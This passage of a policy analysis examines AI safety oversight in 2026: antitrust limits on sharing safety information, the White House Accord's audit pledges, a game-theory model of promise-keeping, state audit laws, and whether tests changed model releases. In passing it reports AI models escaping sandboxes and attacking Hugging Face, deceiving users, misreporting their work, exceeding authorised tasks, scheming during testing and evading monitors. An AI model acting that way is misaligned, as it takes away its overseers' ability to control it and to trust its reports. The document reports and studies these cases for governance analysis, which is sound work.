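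Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for one, which he thought would protect established companies from challengers. Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any developer with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under the previous administration, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

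OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, similarly said on 15 September that the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind about safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

Companies still have some reason for doubt. In December 2024 the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described some arrangements that regulators would normally not challenge. The two agencies asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026. The comment period closed in May, and they had not issued a replacement when aicentral wrote some time later. Meserole asked Congress in June for clearer guidance on what security information companies can share. In the meantime, a group of developers can request a business review, in which they describe a planned arrangement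 to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrower antitrust exemption than a slowdown would need. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill. *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, published by Asianet Newsable and citing Bloomberg, said the proposal was already part of the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported that some members of Congress were still pushing in November to add chip export controls to the bill. It is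 not clear whether the exemption survived.

Competition law does not seem to explain why there is no public trace of a warning in June, because OpenAI could have described how its agents escaped without mentioning prices, customers or release dates.

### Trade secrets and liability

Trade secrets may be a greater obstacle. A company can describe a jailbreak by sharing the prompt, but to explain why a model misbehaves, it may have to reveal how it trained the model. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property. That protection makes members more willing to share, but they can still withhold the details a competitor would need to find the same fault in its own training.

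The Forum's brief acknowledges that members will also share less if they fear regulatory penalties or legal liability. If OpenAI had written to its competitors about escaped agents in June, California could now try to use that message in its lawsuit as evidence of what the company knew. An exemption from competition law alone would not remove this risk. Lawmakers could protect sharing, for example by barring courts from treating a prompt warning as an admission of fault, while still holding companies responsible for the harm their models cause.

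## Joint safety promises and the laws that ask for audits

Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share warnings, but they did not agree to let anyone check whether they do. On 29 September 2026, six companies made a wider promise that includes audits when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is named after the term Trump has told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Infosecurity Magazine lists the executives who signed as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Forum, are not on the list.

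### What the Accord promises

The commitments fit on one page. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits". *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes each layer.

| Layer | Commitment | What the company can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from hacking other systems | How well the controls must work |
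| Internal team | Ensure that the controls operate as intended and that someone fixes any problems | Whether the team reports to management |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls operate as intended | Whom to hire, and what they can see and publish |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from all of these groups and ensure that the company fixes problems | What to do about a serious finding |

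This resembles the Three Lines Model, but the internal team may not qualify as internal audit, because it could be part of management or end up checking fixes it made itself.

The external auditor checks a claim about controls, and the result depends on what the company intended those controls to do. A filter designed to stop half of all dangerous requests operates as intended if it stops half. The audit doesn't require anyone to judge whether releasing the model was justified despite the remaining risk.

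According to the National Law Review, the Accord has no rules on auditors' qualifications or independence, no test methods and no duty to publish results. It also names no auditors and gives the government no power to select or approve them. A company that breaks its promise faces no penalty, and no federal agency supervises compliance.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour. In her example, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai's firm sells AI assurance, so she would probably profit from stricter rules. But the range is already visible in Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI and the six METR employees working inside Anthropic, which could both count as independent assessments.

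Existing professional standards could fill part of the gap. Desai points to a joint offering from the accountants' body AICPA and the certifier AIUC. It combines SOC 2 examinations, which cover a company's security and similar controls, with technical tests of AI agents, which assessors repeat every quarter. This would probably suit a business buying an AI agent better than a board worried about biological weapons.

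Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* noted at the time that nothing the government had released gave the group a role in enforcing the Accord. After the group's first meeting, Clayton said it had "set out a protocol and path" for implementation, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The group has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play in regulating AI.

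The Accord is a lighter approach than the voluntary scheme Trump ordered in June, under which the government would examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the two as pointing in opposite directions. The Accord's signatories did accept that it may eventually make sense to turn their commitments into law.

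### The December deadlines

On 3 December, members of the task force met the six companies and set dates, which CNA (2026) reports from a White House statement.

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
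| 31 January 2027 | "Will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditors may arrive a month before the standards they need are ready. They could use that month to criticise the drafts, but helping to write a company's standard would make them less independent when they later apply it. The standards are also internal, so each company could write a different one.

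The wording is weakest for the board meeting, although that should be the easiest step to schedule. A committee that reviews compliance with the Accord could also confirm that the company had hired an auditor without learning what the auditor found.

### What each company has done

OpenAI presents its agreements with four outside assessors as support for its Accord commitments, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. The agreements match the commitments only partly, because the Accord also covers biological and chemical threats, and none of the four projects focuses on those. OpenAI could use its existing Safety and Security Committee as the board committee.

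Anthropic covers more of the list, on less even terms. Besides METR's embedded team, it has engaged the nonprofit SecureBio to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report. It is also arranging model evaluations and adversarial testing with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access:

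- In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge in public.
- In the highest tier, they have similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

METR has the highest tier and SecureBio the lowest, so Anthropic can block publication of SecureBio's review of biological weapons risk but not of METR's findings. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

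In August, Google DeepMind researchers described a pilot of a different safeguard, in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" (quoted in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). Hiding the prompts prevents a developer from training its model to pass the test. The pilot and OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises to admit outside evaluators all came before the Accord, so the Accord deserves little credit for them.

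It is unclear how much progress Meta, Nvidia and xAI had made by early December, and CNA names no auditor for any of the six companies. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet, are listed companies with independent audit committees, so they could meet the last layer's requirements by widening an existing committee's duties. Directors chosen for their knowledge of accounting might then have to judge a report on whether a model deceives its monitors.

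The companies can draw on an existing proposal when they write their standards. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let assessors publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access, Reuters reports. A company that adopted these terms would settle much of what the Accord leaves open about external auditors. Companies would still choose their own assessors, which experts told Reuters was a concern.

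### How companies kept earlier promises

AI developers have made joint promises at the White House before. In July 2023, seven companies accepted eight voluntary commitments, and nine more companies joined later. The commitments included testing models with internal and external red teams, protecting unreleased model weights, sharing information about risks, and reporting publicly on what the models could do.

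The commitments in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* have significant limits. Those that concerned particular models covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4. The red-teaming promise applied to major public releases. It would not have covered the internal model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release that model. The Accord is better on this point because it covers training.

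In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies' disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure only the compliance that the public can see. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero, and some secrecy about security is sensible. But a promise that nobody outside the company can check gives the public little reason for confidence, and the researchers recommend that companies publish verifiable evidence of how they meet their commitments. High scores also call for caution, since OpenAI ranked first a year before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

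Sixteen companies made a second set of promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four others signed later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define in them the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

Most of the signatories published a framework, but Stelling and colleagues gave most of the frameworks low scores. The promise to stop has fared worse. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge to pause in February 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the text it signed in Seoul.

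In the AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, a panel of independent experts grades companies' safety practices more broadly. The December 2025 edition covered eight developers, including every Accord signatory except Nvidia. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta and xAI, received a D or D−. No company received better than a D for its preparation for existential risks from AI. The grades depend partly on the experts' views of what companies should do, so a low grade does not prove that a company broke a promise.

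The record suggests that companies usually publish the documents they promise, but are less reliable when a promise is expensive to keep or outsiders cannot see whether they have kept it. Companies may therefore be more reliable about hiring an auditor by 31 December than about acting on the auditor's findings, which can be expensive or hard for outsiders to check.

### When is it worth keeping a promise?

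A simple game shows why companies might break a promise that they all want everyone to keep. Suppose companies A and B have each promised to finish a long safety test before launching a new model. Each can wait for the result or ship early. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is, first for A and then for B.

| | B waits | B ships early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
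| **A ships early** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 4 by shipping early. If B ships early, A gets 0 by waiting and 1 by shipping early. Either way, A gains 1 by breaking the promise, and so does B. They both ship early and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose an auditor detects a breach with probability p, and a detected breach costs the company 2. On average, shipping early then costs 2p. Waiting is better for A if:

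- B waits and 3 > 4 − 2p, which means p > 0.5
- B ships early and 0 > 1 − 2p, which also means p > 0.5

If the auditor catches more than half of all breaches, each company does better by waiting, whatever the other does. At p = 0.75, a company that ships while the other waits has an expected payoff of 2.5, compared with 3 if it also waits.

More generally, if the penalty is c, waiting is better when p × c is greater than 1, the gain from shipping early.

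| Penalty | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No rate is enough |
| 1 | No rate is enough |
| 1.25 | Above 80% |
| 2 | Above 50% |
| 5 | Above 20% |

Even a perfect auditor won't change a company's behavior if there is no penalty for being caught. If the penalty is no larger than the gain from the violation, the company can treat it as a business expense.

False accusations make the requirement stricter. If the auditor has probability q of accusing a company that waited, and a false accusation costs the company as much as a correct one, waiting is better only if (p − q) × c is greater than 1. Shenoy and colleagues found a detection rate of 51% and a false alarm rate of 31% at one setting. At those rates, the penalty would have to exceed 5, although their auditors had a different task.

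The game assumes that the companies are equally matched, that the promise is clear enough for everyone to recognise a breach, and that no third company ships while the other two wait. A rival outside the agreement would make waiting less worthwhile. Even with these simplifications, the game helps identify a gap in the Accord. External auditors may raise the chance of detecting a breach, but the signatories set no penalty for companies that are caught.

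### Reputation and lawsuits as penalties

Damage to the company's reputation could be that penalty, since customers may leave, staff may resign and governments may choose another supplier. But this works only if people outside the company find out about the breach, and under the Accord they may not. If the auditor catches 80% of breaches and half of those become public, a breach has a 40% chance of becoming public. A reputational loss of 2 would then not be enough in the game, even though the auditor catches far more than half of breaches.

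A developer's reputation also depends on how it compares with its competitors. A customer who is unhappy with one developer can switch to another, but has less reason to if all of them have broken the same promise. After California sued it, OpenAI said that every major lab has the same problem. If that is true, the incidents do less damage to OpenAI's market position.

Competitors can penalize broken promises themselves if they expect to face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose B answers A's breach by shipping early in the next round. If A ships early too, it gets 1 instead of the 3 it could have had, a loss of 2. This gives A a reason to keep its promise without any regulator, provided that B finds out about a breach and A cares enough about future rounds. But the punishment also exposes the public to another round of models released too early.

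A court can make a public promise more costly to break. California is suing OpenAI partly on the claim that the company's statements about safety misled people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If the court treated each of the roughly 80 reported incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits, which could far exceed the fines.

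The Accord's signatories could face similar claims if they tell customers that independent auditors have checked their controls and that is false. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, whose agency can act against companies that deceive consumers, is also one of the task force's leaders. Voluntary promises can therefore carry some legal risk, which gives companies a reason to promise less. It would be hard to prove that a company that said it "will aim" to hold a meeting had deceived anyone by not holding it.

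### What the law requires

Laws can set a penalty in advance, but few require a developer to hire an outside auditor. The last two rows of the table describe early drafts of California bills.

| Measure | Who audits | What they check | Who sees the result | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 8 | A person the developer makes responsible, such as its head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate | Whether the developer assesses and reduces systemic risks adequately | The board or an equivalent body | The underlying legal duties began in August 2025, and enforcement powers in August 2026 |
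| California's SB 53 | No audit required | The developer assesses its own risks and describes any use of outside assessors | The public sees the framework and a report on each new model; a state agency receives summaries of risks from internal use | From 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No independent audit required | The developer's own framework and its handling of risks | The public sees the framework; the state receives incident reports | From 1 January 2027 |
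| Illinois's SB 315 | An independent third party | Compliance | The public sees a summary | From 1 January 2028 |
| California's SB 813 | Private bodies that the state approves | Whether a developer meets the body's safety standards | The developer, with regular reports to the state | No fixed date for developers, who could choose whether to take part |
| California's AB 1405 | Auditors who enrol with the state | Whatever another state law requires them to audit | The company under audit | Enrolment from 2027 |

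The EU code comes closest to requiring the internal audit function that Schuett proposed, but it is voluntary. Companies that do not sign must show in another way that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Meta, which signed the Accord, declined to sign the code in July 2025.

California's SB 53 was the first US law to regulate developers of frontier models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a developer that breaks its own rules can violate state law. Developers must normally report critical safety incidents within 15 days, while New York allows only 72 hours. These reports could make detection more likely even without an auditor, at least for incidents the company notices.

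The weakness of SB 53 is its small penalty, at most $1 million per violation. The law's strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a company of that size takes in about $1.4 million a day. If an early launch raised its revenue by 1% for a year, it would gain $5 million, more than it would lose even if the state were certain to catch it and impose the maximum fine. A developer can also revise its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change.

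The two California bills deal with the supply of auditors. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, announced the company's support for both in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, describing SB 813 as infrastructure for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 as standards for AI auditors. Neither draft required a frontier developer to commission an audit. The bills could still help answer Desai's question about who is qualified, and a register of auditors would be useful to other states that require audits.

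Illinois is the exception. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 2028, it will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries of them, according to MINT Research. AVERI, the auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, endorsed the bill. The audits begin 15 months after the Accord. A developer could release about four major models in that time at the pace Gomez and colleagues cite.

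Illinois will thus legally require an outside check on compliance, the easiest of the four kinds of claim to verify. The Accord's signatories promised an outside check on whether their controls work, which is harder and more informative, but no law holds them to that promise. In both cases the developer commissions the audit, so it can look for a lenient auditor. A developer with a vague safety framework could pass a compliance audit every year, while one with strict rules would risk failing publicly.

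## Have audits changed what AI companies release?

Audits under Illinois's law cannot have changed a release yet, because the first are more than a year away. The evidence so far comes from developers' tests of their own models and from outside reviews they invited. Most of it concerns self-assessment rather than audits in the strict sense. It is still relevant because an unfavorable finding, whether from an auditor or a tester, matters only if the company is willing to act on it.

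A check changed a decision if the release, its timing or its conditions would have differed without it. Suppose a company announces in March that it will launch a model on 1 June. On 10 May its testers find that the model gives useful help with weapons, and the company launches on 1 August with a new filter. The announced plan, the dated finding and the changed launch are strong evidence that the test affected the decision. The evidence would be stronger if the company had already published a rule for responding to such a finding, because it would have committed to the rule before knowing that following it would delay the launch.

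It is usually hard to tell whether an audit changed a release. Companies seldom announce launch dates far ahead, and a launch can slip because processors are scarce or the product isn't good enough. A company facing a lawsuit may have already decided to wait and then cite a safety test as the reason. If the audit finding came after a public incident, embarrassment alone might have led to the same decision.

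### Two launches in spring 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The automated test results looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the update, but some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it on 25 April anyway. Users complained that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

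OpenAI itself described the testers' doubts in a 2 May post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It said it had weighed their impressions against the positive results and made the wrong decision. None of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch and to give more weight to testers' impressions.

The company changed the release because of users' complaints, not the testers' warning. Its mistake is easy to understand, because the testers had only a feeling and the measurements all contradicted it. An auditor who reports an impression would also find it hard to persuade a company against such measurements.

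A month later, a test result seems to have changed how Anthropic released a model. The company launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models. It added classifiers to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and strengthened protections against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's policy required these measures for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make such weapons. After testing Opus 4, Anthropic could no longer rule out that it had this ability, though the company had not concluded that it did.

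Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, on the same day under the older, weaker standard because the tests had ruled out the dangerous ability. Both models faced the same competitors, regulators and press coverage, so these don't explain why only one got the extra safeguards. Anthropic might have protected its best model more heavily without any test, but its policy had linked the safeguards to the test result in advance.

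### Advice from outside assessors

Apollo Research tested an early version of Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing it, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic published this advice in the system card and said that it had also seen similar problems itself and had largely fixed them in the final model.

Anthropic did not release the version Apollo objected to, but this is weak evidence that Apollo's advice changed what Anthropic released. Developers make many early versions that they never intend to sell, and Anthropic's staff might have fixed the faults without Apollo's help. Showing that the advice made a difference would require knowing what Anthropic had planned for that version before Apollo gave it.

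METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol had even less visible effect. METR concluded that the model did not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework, and it reports no change to the model, its safeguards or its launch. OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says the two had informally agreed that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. It also says its own conclusions did not change, but it still tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

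A favourable conclusion gave OpenAI no reason to stop a launch, so only an unfavourable one would show whether the company was willing to act on an audit's findings. METR's criticism of Anthropic's sabotage reports led the company to revise them, but there is no public sign that the criticism changed a release.

### Limits on Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

A company can also release a model to fewer people or with fewer abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws, to selected organisations that could use it to repair their systems. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought it had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a techtrenches.dev commentary very critical of the company.

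If Amodei's estimate of the cost, given months afterwards, is right, the restriction was expensive, and publicity alone is unlikely to explain it. But a developer short of computing power might also prefer to start with a few customers, and a model that is too dangerous to sell sounds impressive. Anthropic did change the conditions of release, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the four months was due to what its testers found.

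The evidence is better for GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI's rule on Critical models had been in its framework since April 2025. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that, after internal evaluations, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its tests, slowed development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

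On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and said that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber features at first. It planned to extend access to more defenders later through its Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), so they could disrupt ordinary customers' work. OpenAI put the model on general release on 3 September, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

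OpenAI followed a similar sequence with biology. In June 2025, it announced extra safeguards, tests and security controls while its models were approaching the High level but none had reached it. In both cases the company committed itself publicly while it was still uncertain about the danger, which made the result harder to ignore.

The attack on Hugging Face makes Astra harder to interpret. OpenAI disclosed the attack 17 days before it announced the Astra finding, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. Perhaps either alone would have been enough to make OpenAI tighten security. If so, OpenAI would have done it even without the finding, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that the finding had no influence.

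The limits on Astra's cyber features are easier to attribute to the tests. They apply to particular abilities of one model, and OpenAI could not have learned from a break-in by other models which of Astra's features to restrict. The finding did not prevent a release, and Astra was on the market 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI had given no earlier launch date, so outsiders cannot tell whether the warning delayed the release, or by how long.

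### The release OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not do so. In internal tests, the model had deceived users more often than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it also went beyond its authorised tasks without asking for further instructions.

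This is the strongest public case of a check stopping a release. The finding was specific to the model and came from OpenAI's own tests, before any customer had used the model. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's researchers had raised the concerns. The timing was also bad for business, because Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same day and OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day.

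OpenAI had other reasons to be cautious that week. Its president was due at the White House the next day, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models, which could have delayed further work on GPT-6.1. A model that misreports its work is also a poor product, so managers might have held it back even if they cared only about sales.

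The political pressure explains caution in general better than it explains this decision. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to satisfy Washington, it could also have restricted GPT-6 Astra, which it had released 25 days earlier and kept selling. But postponing a product costs much less than withdrawing one that customers already use. GPT-6.1 was also an update, so OpenAI still had a flagship model to sell.

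It is harder to rule out that GPT-6.1 was simply a poor product. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in how it reported its actions to users. Both are safety problems in an agent with access to important systems, but they would also annoy business customers. A company's response to a test that found dangerous skill at making weapons would show more clearly what it will give up for safety, because that skill doesn't make the product worse for most buyers.

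Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Customers expecting an update in October therefore waited 17 to 47 days longer, depending on the planned date. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mostly promotes the new model's professional work and lower cost.

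The successor was skilled at evading monitors, so it was not safer in every respect. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", but unless OpenAI publishes the score at which deception blocks a release, readers cannot tell whether the model improved enough or the company lowered its standard.

Meta has made a similar claim with much less detail. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He said this while implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and the example suits his argument because it suggests that companies can restrain themselves. To assess the claim, an outsider would need to know the original release date, what Meta found and why it later considered the problem solved.

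### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI has paused training as well as releases. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy, one of the changes covered in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The attack and the Astra finding both contributed to those changes, so the pause cannot be attributed to the tests alone.

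The pause in September was more clearly a reaction. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The problem was found only after the model had left its permitted environment. OpenAI was also under intense scrutiny because of earlier incidents, so it could hardly have continued as before.

During the pause, however, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, some of which let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI patched the flaws and tightened its network restrictions before it resumed training on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

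The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI also barred the training systems from the internet. The September incident alone might have led OpenAI to do this, but the company had to find unknown flaws before it could patch them. So the incident probably caused the pause, while the exercise changed the conditions under which OpenAI resumed. OpenAI says its agents found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. That is reassuring only to the extent that the agents were as resourceful as the models OpenAI plans to train.

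### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced several kinds of restraint in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. News reports sometimes conflated them. For example, Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week delay to a model's release. Other outlets, including Scripps News in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, say the six weeks apply to the start of training for a future model.

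| Decision | Reason Anthropic gave | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Pause general release of new frontier models | Classifiers against misuse were not good enough | Until they improve |
| Limit staff use of a frontier model | Testing was unfinished, and monitoring and controls needed strengthening | Not stated |
| Move the start of training for the next model from November to January | Higher standards for security and alignment | At least six weeks |
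| Wait before using a new frontier model to help build later ones | To keep AI from improving itself without human involvement | 14 days |

The release pause comes closest to passing the test. Amodei, quoted by Johnson, says Anthropic found that its classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, and delayed some launches as a result. An evaluation of a control therefore seems to have delayed releases before any reported harm from those models. But without the models' names, their planned release dates or the classifiers' failure rates, nobody outside Anthropic can verify the sequence. The company had also released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, so its newest products were already on sale.

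The limit on staff use is stricter than Anthropic's policy, which lets employees use a model before the company publishes its risk analysis. It also slows the company's research, and the public would not have noticed if Anthropic had done nothing.

The training delay is better documented but has a weaker connection to any audit finding. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, Anthropic said it had recently chosen to delay training of a new base model by more than a month to improve protection against theft of the weights. techtrenches.dev points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. But it accepts that Anthropic probably did change its schedule, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

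In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that Amodei said neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. Anthropic had raised its own standards and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Those issues could have influenced the decision, but it is not clear how many Anthropic found before it chose to wait.

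METR's report on how fast Anthropic was improving its models came out after the prospectus, so its publication did not cause the delay. Managers may have known the early results, but neither the prospectus nor the news reports connect those results to the delay.

Money could also partly explain the delay. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and a reputation for care may appeal to some customers and investors. techtrenches.dev notes that the shares rose about 7% on the day the delay made the news, though an index provider was adding them to its indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow it relative to its competitors. Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

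The 14-day wait is too new to have changed much. Anthropic exempts research on alignment, security and safety, and decides which work qualifies. An embedded evaluator could check how Anthropic applies the rule by comparing the date a model finished training with the logs of who used it and for what.

Anthropic has claimed before that it put restraint ahead of commercial advantage. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed its first version of Claude by about six months because it was unsure of the technology's safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not, and that outside pressure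 sometimes forces its decisions in ways that are hard to see.

### How the cases compare

The table groups the cases by what happened to the release or the training run. A case that fits more than one group appears under the change that the evidence supports best.

| Result | Case | Who raised the problem | Before or after harm | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release stopped or delayed | First Claude | Anthropic | Before | Its own later account is the evidence |
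| Release stopped or delayed | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's researchers | Before | Poor product; political pressure |
| Release stopped or delayed | Meta's Muse model, 2026 | Meta | Unclear | Ordinary development delay |
| Release stopped or delayed | New Anthropic models, November 2026 | Anthropic | Before | Publicity; recent launches reduced the cost |
| Conditions changed | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic's testers | Before | Extra caution with its best model |
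| Conditions changed | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | Before | Limited computing power; publicity |
| Conditions changed | GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | OpenAI's testers | Before harm from Astra, after the Hugging Face attack | The attack |
| Conditions changed | Staff use of an Anthropic model, 2026 | Anthropic | Before | Its own account is the evidence |
| Process changed afterwards | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI's testers, then users | After | Users' complaints |
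| Process changed afterwards | OpenAI's training pause, September 2026 | OpenAI | After | Scrutiny after earlier incidents |
| Decision only documented | Early version of Opus 4, May 2025 | Apollo Research | Before | Anthropic had seen the faults too |
| Decision only documented | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Before | METR did not object to the release |

The table omits the delay to Anthropic's next training run because the company linked it to a higher standard, not to a particular finding. It also omits OpenAI's two-week pause in August because outsiders cannot separate the pause's two causes.

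Companies' own tests have changed releases, most credibly those of Opus 4, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra. Developers usually added safeguards, restricted access or waited a few weeks. None of these cases shows a company permanently giving up a capability. That may be reasonable if the safeguards work, but the companies' own staff decided that they did.

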